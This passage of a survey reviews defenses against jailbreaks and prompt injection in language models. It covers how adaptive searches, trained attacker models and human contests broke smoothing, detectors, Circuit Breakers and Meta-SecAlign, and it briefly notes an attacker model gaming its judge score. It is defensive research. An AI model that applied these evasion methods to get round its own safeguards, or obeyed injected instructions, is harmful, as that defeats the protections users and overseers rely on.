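$$\mathrm{ASR}(i)\approx ae^{-bi}+c,$$

where $i$ is the number of changed characters. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, $a$ was 0.292, $b$ was 0.376 and $c$ was 0.013. The ASR was therefore about 31% with no changes and 4% after six, and more changes could never bring it below 1.3%. An exponential makes sense if a suffix depends on a few critical characters and each random change has the same chance of hitting one. PAIR's prompts generally declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher rate.

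Contrary to the premise, fewer than k changes often break an attack, so the defense works better than the formula predicts. But some attacks survive k or more changes, which also contradicts the premise. These attacks make the defense worse than predicted, and a guarantee has to allow for them.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra proposed a weaker premise, which they call $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable. After at least k changes to the suffix, the attack may still work, but with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. If $P_{k+}$ is the chance that at least k changes land in the suffix, then

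$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)P_{k+},$$

and this value goes into the same voting formula. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives back essentially the original guarantee.

They illustrate it with an organization that wants to stop 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 5%. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the characters puts at least six changes in the suffix about 98% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, though by their formula two would be enough, because nearly every copy stops the attack on its own.

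The estimate of $\varepsilon$ comes from a curve averaged over many prompts, but the formula needs the probability for the particular prompt the attacker sends. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives one random change in twenty, in which case voting works very well. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty survives almost any change, and voting would almost never stop it. An attacker who can try several suffixes could find that one and keep using it.

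Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, and they note that the curve must be remeasured for each combination of model and attack. The new guarantee is more realistic than the old one, but it covers only attacks that someone has already measured.

### An audit of the assumptions

Pratap and colleagues went further in August 2026 by examining the assumptions behind every common type of input defense. Before looking at the data, they chose six defenses, wrote down the assumption behind each, and predicted what the results would look like if attacks in ordinary language violated it.

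They ran six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation: Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4, Granite 4.1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6. The 100 public jailbreaks included role-play, hypothetical scenarios, paraphrased requests and altered instructions. A separate set of attacks spread a harmful request over four conversation turns. A version of Llama Guard judged the answers, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

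The table lists the assumptions and the mean ASR over the six models.

| Defense | Assumption about attacks | Mean ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | The harmful part is a suffix that a few changed characters will break | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | The harmful part is a short suffix, and deleting it exposes the request | 13.16% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding some words and filling the gaps removes the attack but keeps the meaning | 10.66% |
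| Semantic smoothing | Rewrites that keep the meaning break the attack | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are less predictable than ordinary text | 11.53% |
| Sequential monitor | Suspicion builds up over a conversation before any harm is done | 42.10% (four-turn attacks) |

None of the five defenses against single prompts lowered the mean by more than 2.67 points, even though nobody had designed the attacks to beat them.

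The averages combine models that behaved very differently. With no defense, Gemma, DeepSeek, OLMo and Qwen refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite answered 56. Four of the six models had no failures for a defense to prevent, which pulls every average toward zero and makes the differences look small. On Phi-4 and Granite together, successful jailbreaks rose from 80 to 87 with SmoothLLM.

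With SmoothLLM, 91 of 600 conversations ended in a jailbreak, against 80 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the increase came from Phi-4, where the ASR rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues think that the typos left the attack's meaning intact but disturbed the surface features that the model's refusals depend on. This is plausible, since Jain and colleagues had seen Vicuna answer more harmful requests when BPE-dropout split them into unusual tokens. If this explanation is right, more typos should raise the ASR further on models like Phi-4, but the audit did not test this because it used only one setting, with 10% of characters changed.

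The Phi-4 result was statistically significant on its own ($p\approx0.03$), but the audit covered 30 combinations of model and defense, and one or two would pass that test by luck. Other results in the audit suggest how much the rates vary from run to run. Gemma refused everything with no defense but answered 5% of the prompts behind the perplexity filter, and DeepSeek answered 11% behind erase-and-check. These defenses are only supposed to block prompts, so they shouldn't make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse. The audit is strong evidence that SmoothLLM doesn't help against these attacks, but only weak evidence that it makes them more effective.

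Erase-and-check performed almost exactly as predicted. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the program could delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (about 200 tokens at the 50% setting). If the jailbreaks had a harmful core with a detachable tail, deleting more text should have exposed more of them. But when a jailbreak uses a story to persuade a model to drop its rules, removing the last paragraph leaves the story essentially unchanged.

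Self-denoised smoothing had the lowest average. It hides 30% of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps, and votes over seven such copies. The ASR fell from 56% to 28% on Granite, which is too much to be chance, but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. When most of a role-play prompt is visible, the natural way to fill the gaps is to restore the role-play, so Pratap and colleagues regard the defense as rebuilding the attack. That doesn't explain the large drop on Granite, where they suggest that hiding words sometimes removes enough of the role-play to weaken the attack.

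The sequential monitor did worst, although its designers built it for this kind of attack. It checks the whole conversation after every turn and is meant to stop it before the model gives a harmful answer. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 (42.10%) ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of those. It raised a false alarm in 15% of the others. The paper that introduced the monitor reported a 93% success rate on its own benchmark. Part of the gap may come from the audit, because Pratap and colleagues had to supply a rule for adding up suspicion over several turns, which the original paper didn't specify. They also don't report the ASR for the same conversations without the monitor, so the results don't show whether it helped.

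The multi-turn attacks also changed which models looked safe. They succeeded 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek, which had refused every single-turn prompt, and 34.9% of the time against Qwen. OLMo did best, at 5%. On single-turn prompts, choosing a better model helped far more than adding any of the defenses, but a good single-turn record didn't predict how a model would do in a conversation.

The audit didn't measure how often the single-prompt defenses rejected harmless requests, which a developer would also need to know before using one.

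### How researchers test smoothing defenses now

By May 2026, tests of new smoothing defenses went beyond recorded GCG suffixes. Lin and colleagues tested their disrupt-and-rectify method, which randomly damages the prompt and then rewrites it, against fixed prompts from three attacks and against a version of PAIR that could revise its prompts with the defense in place. They ran the same tests on older defenses. The table gives PAIR's success rate.

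| Defense | Vicuna, fixed | Vicuna, adaptive | GPT-3.5, fixed | GPT-3.5, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | 96% | 98% | 42% | 46% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 34% | 40% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 20% | 22% | 12% | 16% |

Disrupt-and-rectify stopped far more of PAIR's attacks than SmoothLLM did. It let through a few more than erase-and-check, but Vicuna with this defense still met 36.7% of the explicit requirements in harmless prompts, close to the 38.1% it met with no defense. This is an improvement over defenses that force a choice between safety and useful answers.

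Adapting PAIR made surprisingly little difference, at most eight points on Vicuna, but PAIR may be too weak to reveal much. In tests with fixed prompts, AutoDAN-Turbo was the stronger attack on disrupt-and-rectify for three of the four models, and it succeeded 56% of the time against SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues didn't run an adaptive version of AutoDAN-Turbo. They didn't run adaptive GCG either, although Robey and colleagues had tried a version of it on SmoothLLM.

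The paper's title promises a guaranteed defense, and the guarantee is again conditional. To stop an attack with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, each copy must stop it with probability

$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\epsilon}.$$

With ten copies and a target of 95%, this requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. The bound is rather loose, since the exact voting formula requires only about 0.70. More importantly, it gives no reason to expect $\alpha$ to be that high for the next attack. Lin and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ rises steadily as the program damages more of the prompt, which replaces k with another unknown number that still depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses.

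## Defenses fitted to recorded attacks

In the defenses described so far, a person chose what to block or disturb. A developer can instead collect attacks that have worked and let a program learn the defense from them. The developer then doesn't have to specify in advance what the attacks have in common, as a blocklist requires, but no one can be sure what the program has learned.

### Training a model, a prompt or a detector

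In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself to resist prompt injection, where the hostile text is in data such as an email or a web page. They took ordinary requests that came with data and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the name of a dish and a question about the origins of yoga. The undefended model answered the request and the inserted question separately. Training then made the answer to the request more likely and the answer to the inserted question less likely.

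Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, trained a protective prompt without changing the model. Their method, RPO, works much like GCG in reverse, searching for a string of 20 tokens that makes the model refuse. The string goes after the user's message, as part of the system prompt. They optimized it on Llama 2 with 25 harmful requests and three attacks: GCG, PAIR and a popular hand-written jailbreak. The search took a few hours, and the same string could protect other models.

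A developer can also train a detector, a separate and usually much smaller model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. According to Nasr and colleagues, Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard were all made by training a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor, another detector, is proprietary. A detector requires no changes to the main model, so a developer can add one to a model that belongs to another company.

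### Overfitting to the collection

Suppose the cinema from the earlier examples saves 200 messages that got its chatbot to reveal an ending, and trains a detector on most of them along with some ordinary messages. In 95% of the saved messages, the customer claims to need the ending for work, so the detector learns to flag any mention of a job. It catches about 95% of the attacks that the cinema kept aside for testing. But it misses a message from a customer who says she had to leave before the last scene because her baby started crying, and the chatbot tells her how the film ends. It also blocks a nurse who asks for a showing after her shift.

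A defense overfits when it learns something that was true of its training examples but not of other cases. Chen and colleagues found this in SecAlign, the defense that Meta-SecAlign was meant to improve. SecAlign's training data always had the inserted instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an AI agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request. With this training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed only 15.5% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, and sometimes returned nothing at all. Moving about half of the inserted instructions to the beginning of the data raised the completion rate to 84.5%.

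The faulty model also had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, compared with 1.9% for the corrected one, since a model that ignores its user is hard to hijack. Chen and colleagues noticed the shortcut because it ruined the model's performance on ordinary tasks. If a shortcut affects only security, it may go unnoticed until an attacker tries something that wasn't in the training data.

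Nasr and colleagues argue that overfitting is worse in security than elsewhere. A program that sorts photographs can still be useful if it handles only familiar kinds of pictures, because most new ones will be similar. Attackers, however, have a strong incentive to try attacks that a defense wasn't built to handle.

### Generating new attacks during training

Training on a fixed collection means choosing the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

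$$\min_\theta\sum_i L(\theta,x_i,a_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a request, $a_i$ is the recorded attack that goes with it, and $L$ is large when the attack works. The model can solve this by learning any trait that the recorded attacks share. The alternative is to search for a new attack at every step:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{a\in A}L(\theta,x_i,a).$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks that the search can produce. If the model starts relying on a superficial trait, the search can find an attack without that trait, which becomes the next training example. Nasr and colleagues point out that only this kind of adversarial training gave image classifiers meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack in $A$.

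The limit to $A$ matters for language models too. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, a model trained on continually updated GCG suffixes. R2D2 had an ASR of only 5.9% under GCG, but *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) later broke it on all 50 test requests with a different attack. *HarmBench* had suggested that training might need several kinds of attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports the same weakness in prompt-injection defenses, where adversarial training stays brittle if the generated examples don't cover enough strategies.

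RPO falls between the two approaches. Every 50 steps, Zhou and colleagues generated new GCG and PAIR prompts with the protective string in place, then paired each request with whichever jailbreak was most effective at that point. The hand-written jailbreak stayed the same throughout.

On JailbreakBench, the string cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna. It cut the hand-written jailbreak's success rate on Vicuna only from 79% to 70%. On HarmBench, which covers a wider range of harmful requests, PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. The attack was familiar, since the string had been optimized against PAIR, but the unfamiliar requests may partly explain this weak result.

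Zhou and colleagues also let attackers optimize against the finished string. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose only from 16% to 20%, and GCG's from 0% to 1%. This was a fairly careful evaluation for early 2024. However, they warned in their theoretical analysis that the protection could weaken against an attacker stronger than the one used in training.

### Circuit Breakers and harmful answers

Andy Zou, who had also led the work on GCG, and colleagues tried to build a defense that was not fitted to any attack (Zou, Phan et al., 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*). They reasoned that an attacker can word a request in endless ways, but the attack succeeds only if the model produces a harmful answer, and the model's internal activity while doing so should not depend on how the request was worded.

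They therefore trained on harmful answers. For a model that already refused well, they removed the harmful requests and kept only the answers. Let $h_0$ be the original model's internal representation of such an answer and $h_\theta$ the trained model's. Training minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\cos(h_0,h_\theta)\big),$$

which is zero once the two representations are at right angles. A second term keeps the representations of ordinary conversations close to what they were. If the model starts on a harmful answer anyway, its internal state should no longer support finishing it, and the text is meant to break off or become incoherent.

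Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic". On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across a range of attacks that they had not used in training. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

Nasr and colleagues later achieved a 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers. They grouped it with defenses trained on existing attacks and described it as generating adversarial examples for training. This doesn't match the original paper, in which recorded attacks played a smaller role. Zou and colleagues used fixed attacks from HarmBench to choose the method's settings.

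The result is therefore poor evidence that training on recorded attack prompts causes overfitting, but it counts against the claim that a defense can be independent of the attack. Zou and colleagues needed their training data to cover the relevant harmful outputs, and an attack might get the model to give the same information in a form the training answers didn't cover. The defense would then be overfitted to its training answers rather than to recorded attacks. Neither paper tests this explanation.

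*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024) had already shown that the defense was weaker than its first tests suggested. Zou and colleagues had tested an attack that changes the numbers representing the prompt inside the model, without having to find actual words. It succeeded 15.7% of the time on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama 3 model, both with Circuit Breakers. Schwinn and Geisler used a different optimizer and starting text, which raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they sampled 20 answers per request during the attack, every request produced at least one harmful answer.

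Nobody can run this attack on a hosted chatbot, because it needs direct access to the model's internals, and both papers call it unrealistically strong for that setting. It also succeeded every time on Llama 2 and Vicuna, so the weakness isn't specific to Circuit Breakers. Its success undermined the original test, in which Circuit Breakers appeared strongly resistant mainly because the attack was badly tuned.

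### Twelve defenses against four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defenses against attackers who could adapt. The attackers all followed roughly the same process of proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the most promising attempts.

One attacker was GCG, used only on RPO. Another was a language model trained against the defended system and rewarded for successful attacks. It had five attempts in each session and 32 sessions per request. The third was an evolutionary search of up to 800 queries, in which a separate model scored attempts from 1 to 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the better ones. The fourth was more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

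Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best on each defense, because they don't consider a defense robust if even one adaptive attack beats it. The results therefore aren't a ranking of the defenses. The table gives the results for RPO, Circuit Breakers, Meta-SecAlign and the four detectors. The earlier figures for the first three come from the original evaluations, and those for the detectors come from Nasr and colleagues' own test of a fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

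| Defense | Threat | Earlier ASR | Adaptive ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | 6% (PAIR on GPT-4) | 96% (GCG), 98% (trained attacker) |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 3.8% (average on Llama 3) | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
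| PIGuard | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |

With no detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attack success rate of 30% under the fixed attack and 100% under the adaptive one. Compared with this baseline, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly stopped even the fixed attack. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and was the most effective detector against the adaptive one, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion by the same amount and gave less protection.

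The detectors had difficulty because many successful injections looked like routine office instructions. Only someone who knew what the user wanted could tell that they were out of place. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many genuine instructions.

The other five defenses did no better. StruQ, an earlier defense that also trains the model to separate requests from data, failed in every case tested. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the two written-instruction defenses described earlier, did little against the search. (Sander Schulhoff, who had published a guide to Prompt Sandwiching, was one of the researchers who broke it.)

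Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming data, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. Its developers had trained that model against simulated adaptive attacks, but the trained attacker got past it every time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the data probably caused them. On a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with it.

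A fixed test also can't measure a defense if the attack always fails without one, as happened with GPT-5 Mini. Every defense would have scored a perfect 0% on that model. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 81% with Protect AI's detector, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. PIGuard and Spotlighting may therefore have helped this model a good deal, which the headline figures obscure. But each figure comes from one search on each of at most 80 scenarios, and Nasr and colleagues expected a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too.

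Nasr and colleagues also had to guard against false successes. In the StruQ tests, the trained attacker learned to raise its score through repetition without getting around the defense. They checked all the successful attacks by hand and warned that a language model used as a judge can be fooled like any other model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

This study tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten defenses against prompt injections, and success against one threat doesn't imply success against the other.

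In a prompt injection, the system can often distinguish the user's text from outside text, so a defense can simply treat outside text as information and never as instructions. This works whether or not the instructions are harmful, and Meta-SecAlign's training examples are all harmless. In a jailbreak, the hostile text comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, so the model has to work out which instructions to refuse without a label to identify them.

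The Meta-SecAlign result is good evidence about learning from recorded examples, but only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The study's direct evidence about jailbreaks covers only two defenses.

### What people found that the search missed

The contest used AgentDojo tasks, so it covered only prompt injection. Participants wrote text that an agent would encounter in its data, then watched what the agent did. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defense was present, but each challenge had at least one successful attack.

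Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defense. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors people, because a scenario counted as a success if any of up to several hundred participants solved it, while the search had only one run per scenario. They thought that several independent runs would have improved the search's score considerably.

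Comparing the search with single participants is fairer in that respect. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A good automated attack therefore performed roughly as well as a dedicated individual, but a large and varied group found weaknesses that it missed.

The share of submissions that worked is much harder to interpret. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. Participants differed in skill and could submit many small variations of a prompt that worked, so the higher rate doesn't mean the detector helped attackers. MELON appeared to cut the rate on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. That would be an obstacle for a casual attacker, but participants still got past it.

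### Were the attackers too strong?

The study gave its attackers several advantages. The trained attacker received the methods section of each defense's paper. The search could make 800 attempts, and when it faced a detector, it received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision. The scores show which rejected prompts came closer to passing, which makes the search much easier than it would be for most real attackers, who get only a refusal.

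The objection about feedback is strongest for Model Armor, which runs on Google's servers. It has less force for Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard, because anyone can download them and read off the scores on their own computer. The human results also help to answer it, since the participants succeeded without being told which defense they faced. (They could, however, watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which an outsider usually can't.)

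Successful searches usually needed far fewer attempts than the limit of 800. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, they took a median of 13 queries. The four detectors raised the median to between 21 and 46. Against Meta-SecAlign the median was 37, compared with 14 for the Llama model it was built from. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Even 40 attempts could be a lot in practice. A company can suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious prompts. Somebody who plants an instruction in an email may never learn what the recipient's agent did with it. An attacker could develop attacks on a private copy of the system, but the study didn't measure how well they would work on the deployed one.

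Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how hard it would be. The 96% attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign is therefore an estimate of what a capable attacker with good feedback can achieve, and it doesn't predict how often attacks on a deployed agent will succeed.

### Re-tests and replies in 2026

Later tests of Meta-SecAlign supported the study's findings. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that found gaps in the 70-billion-parameter version, and argues that such an attacker will produce attacks unlike those in any fixed training set. *PISmith* (2026) reports tests of the 8-billion-parameter version on 13 benchmarks, where fixed attacks rarely worked but a trained attacker often did. With ten tries per task on one benchmark, an earlier trained attacker succeeded 4% of the time, which would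 have made the defense look nearly perfect, but the new one succeeded 99% of the time.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine defense setups and more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive program that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it was the only defense that worked, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. It probably worked because the developer knew exactly which secrets to look for. Such code would have the limits of a blocklist if used against jailbreaks.

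The 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, citing Nasr and colleagues, and says that prompt injection isn't solved. In the developers' own test, GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter model.

Their fuller reply, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026), changed both the training attacks and the training objective. Sizhe Chen had led the work on Meta-SecAlign, and co-author Chawin Sitawarin had built the search attack for the 2025 study.

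A version of PAIR produced each training example by making 240 attempts to find an injection that worked on the model at that point in training, then keeping the best one. This took 18 hours on 16 data-center GPUs for Llama 3.1 8B, so generating fresh attacks is expensive but feasible for a university group.

The change to the objective is small but important. Let $y_w$ be the answer to the user's request, $y_l$ the answer to the injected instruction, $x_{\text{inj}}$ the prompt with the injection and $\pi_0$ the undefended model. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant, training minimizes

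$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

In Meta-SecAlign, $x$ is the prompt with the injection. The undefended model tends to obey injections, so the trained model scores well by behaving only somewhat better than it. In SecPO, $x$ is the same prompt without the injection, where the undefended model already favors the user's request. The trained model therefore has to match good behavior, and examples where the injection had the largest effect get more weight.

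The table separates the two changes. It gives the success rate of an 800-attempt evolutionary search on a benchmark of ordinary instructions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple fixed attacks, old objective | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Optimized attacks, old objective | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Optimized attacks, new objective | 12.3% | 13.3% |

Chen and colleagues trained the Llama model on fresh attacks. To save money, they trained the Qwen model on a fixed set of attacks recorded during Llama's training. With the old objective, the recorded attacks helped Qwen much less than fresh attacks had helped Llama, as Nasr and colleagues would have predicted, but with the new objective the two models ended up almost equally resistant. Recorded attacks can therefore be useful if a strong search produced them and the training makes good use of them. The failures of 2025 came partly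 from recording weak attacks.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the 2025 study's search on its 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using the Qwen model. The search succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios with no defense, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The model did about as well as before on ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues had not released their code, but one of them confirmed that the reproduction was faithful. Chen and colleagues also published a cheaper version that runs all 80 scenarios for under $200.

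The attacks in the main tests differed from the PAIR search used in training, but they also used language models to write the injections. One of them, TAP, is a refinement of PAIR. In 2025, people had found attacks that the search missed, so a contest with people attacking SecPO would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may still defeat the model. In most of the attacks that still worked, the injected instruction looked like a necessary step in the user's task.

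SecPO also does not cover jailbreaks. Its training needs a clean version of each prompt to show how the model should have answered, and developers can make one by removing the text they inserted. But when a user writes a harmful request as part of a story, there may be no separate text to remove.

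## How long the defenses lasted

SecPO came out in October 2026, so attackers have had little time to work on it. Older defenses have longer records, but the definition of a break determines whether attackers break every new defense within weeks, as people sometimes say.

The table separates three events. A known gap means somebody has shown that the defense fails against an attack it wasn't built to stop. An adaptive break is a published attack of the kind the defense was built for, modified to beat it. An outside test is a comparison of several defenses by researchers who hadn't built the one in question. Each figure is the time from the defense's first public version to the event.

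| Defense | First public | Known gap | Adaptive break | Outside test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filters | August 2023 | 0 days | 14 months | 7 months |
| Paraphrasing | September 2023 | 6 months | 0 days (demonstration only) | 6 months |
| Erase-and-check | September 2023 | 35 months | Ruled out by proof for short suffixes | 14 months |
| SmoothLLM | October 2023 | 5 months | No clear case | 8 months |
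| RPO | January 2024 | – | 20 months | 20 months |
| R2D2 | February 2024 | 0 days | 2 months | 2 months |
| Semantic smoothing | February 2024 | – | 0 days (partial) | 27 months |
| Circuit Breakers | June 2024 | – | 6 weeks | 16 months |

A dash means the developers intended the defense for every kind of jailbreak, so no jailbreak falls outside its scope. The figures are upper limits because some earlier tests may have attracted little notice.

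Several entries are judgment calls. Paraphrasing is listed as lasting zero days because Jain and colleagues got an adversarial string through it in the paper that proposed it, though only with full access to the paraphraser. Semantic smoothing counts as partly broken because an adapted version of the PAIR attack still worked in tests by the defense's developers, but less than half as often as with no defense. SmoothLLM is listed as having no clear adaptive break. PRS, the suffix attack that did best against it, also uses a hand-written template, and hand-written jailbreaks got past SmoothLLM without any suffix, so the template may explain PRS's success. The attack on R2D2 combines methods in a similar way.

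JailbreakBench tested SmoothLLM after about six months, but all four of SmoothLLM's developers worked on that benchmark, so it doesn't count as an outside test.

### Gaps known on the first day

When Alon and Kamfonas introduced their perplexity classifier, they reported that it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in their test set. They also mentioned work from 2020 that used GPT-2 to keep altered text fluent while fooling programs that label parts of speech. They noted that their classifier would be no use against such text if it had the same perplexity as human writing. The basic idea for evading a perplexity filter was therefore about three years old when the first filters against GCG appeared.

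*HarmBench*, the paper that introduced R2D2, also reported that the defense's training on GCG suffixes helped less against attacks that didn't resemble GCG, including PAIR.

Conversely, a defense built on hand-written prompts can leave a model open to computer-generated suffixes. Jain and colleagues trained the Alpaca model for 500 further steps, about a fifth of which used harmful prompts from a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to provoke bad answers. Afterward the model answered 89% of harmful requests without a suffix, down from 95%. With a GCG suffix attached, it answered 95%, down from 96%. Training on fresh suffixes might have worked better but would have taken far too much computation.

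A weakness reported on the day a defense is published is partly a sign of careful reporting. SmoothLLM's weakness took five months to appear in print mainly because its first tests covered only suffixes, although people had been sharing jailbreaks in ordinary language since 2022. The defense itself hadn't become weaker during those five months. In February 2024, SmoothLLM's four developers joined Ji and colleagues in stating that no existing defense resisted meaning-level attacks without an unfavorable trade-off.

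### Fluent attacks in two months, strong ones in fourteen

By the end of October 2023, two months after the perplexity classifier appeared, researchers had published PAIR and two automated attacks both named AutoDAN. All three produced readable prompts, so a perplexity filter had little to detect.

But these attacks were often weak. In tests that Boreiko and colleagues published a year later, attacks designed for fluency succeeded on fewer than one request in five on average. So for a while, a developer could argue that few attacks both passed the filter and worked on a well-trained model.

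That argument became hard to maintain in June 2024, nine months after the first filters. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models protected by perplexity detection, SmoothLLM or both. Their attack works differently from a suffix attack, so it remained unclear whether a suffix attack could do the same. Boreiko and colleagues answered that question in October 2024 with their adapted version of PRS.

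Part of the delay came from weak attacks. In June 2023, a month before GCG, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested the best available attacks on language models for *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They set up cases where they knew a successful adversarial input existed, but the attacks failed to find it. They concluded that such attacks were too weak to distinguish a robust defense from a fragile one. GCG was much stronger, and in April 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues published PRS, which was stronger still.

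Even then, another six months passed before anybody published a version of PRS adapted to perplexity filters. The search itself took less than an hour per prompt. Most of the fourteen months therefore passed before anybody had both a good enough tool and a reason to use it against this defense, so the figure is a poor measure of how hard the filter was to beat.

A weak defense can also last because attacking it takes too much computation. Jain and colleagues mention a 2022 defense for image classifiers that nobody had broken by September 2023, although two analyses suggested that it was insecure and had survived only for this reason.

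### Why the dates can mislead

Many of these papers were in preparation at the same time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues describe a "gold rush" of research on jailbreaks and defenses after GCG. On September 6, 2023, Kumar and colleagues posted *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, which introduced erase-and-check. It was the third defense paper in eleven days. Robey and colleagues posted SmoothLLM on October 5, and PAIR followed on October 12. SmoothLLM's developers also worked on PAIR, and the two projects must have overlapped, so the one-week gap doesn't mean that attackers studied a finished defense and beat it in seven days.

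How long a defense lasted also depends on which date is counted as its start. SmoothLLM was not formally published until 2025, months after Zheng, Pang and colleagues beat it with their attack. In the 2025 version, Robey and colleagues still report improved robustness against GCG, PAIR and two other attacks. The two results are compatible, because a defense can make several attacks less successful and still fail against another.

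Revisions also make the delay hard to measure. The version of the perplexity paper with the 23 missed jailbreaks dates from November 2023 and discusses work that came out after the first version. If Alon and Kamfonas added the test of human-written prompts in that version, the delay was ten weeks rather than zero.

Publication bias is probably a larger problem. Outsiders who fail to break a defense have little to publish, while developers publish their own failed attacks as evidence that the defense works. Suppose outsiders seriously attack 20 of 100 new defenses, break 15, and write papers only about those. A reader will find 15 attacks, all successful, and may conclude that a determined attacker can break any defense, although 5 of the 20 held up. The other 80 will look unbroken because no outsider seriously attacked them.

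Attackers tend to choose defenses that are well known and easy to run. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve well-known ones. They urged developers to release their code and a simple way to try prompts, and they advised academic researchers to spend some time attacking their own defenses by hand. Few people work on attacking defenses. Carlini and Nasr, for example, worked on the June 2023 paper about weak attacks, on GCG, and on the 2025 study of twelve defenses.

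A good initial score doesn't seem to predict that a defense will last. Nasr and colleagues observe that defenses with attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. This observation is more a judgment from experience than a measured correlation, because they don't give a ranking to support it and their attacks varied from one defense to another.

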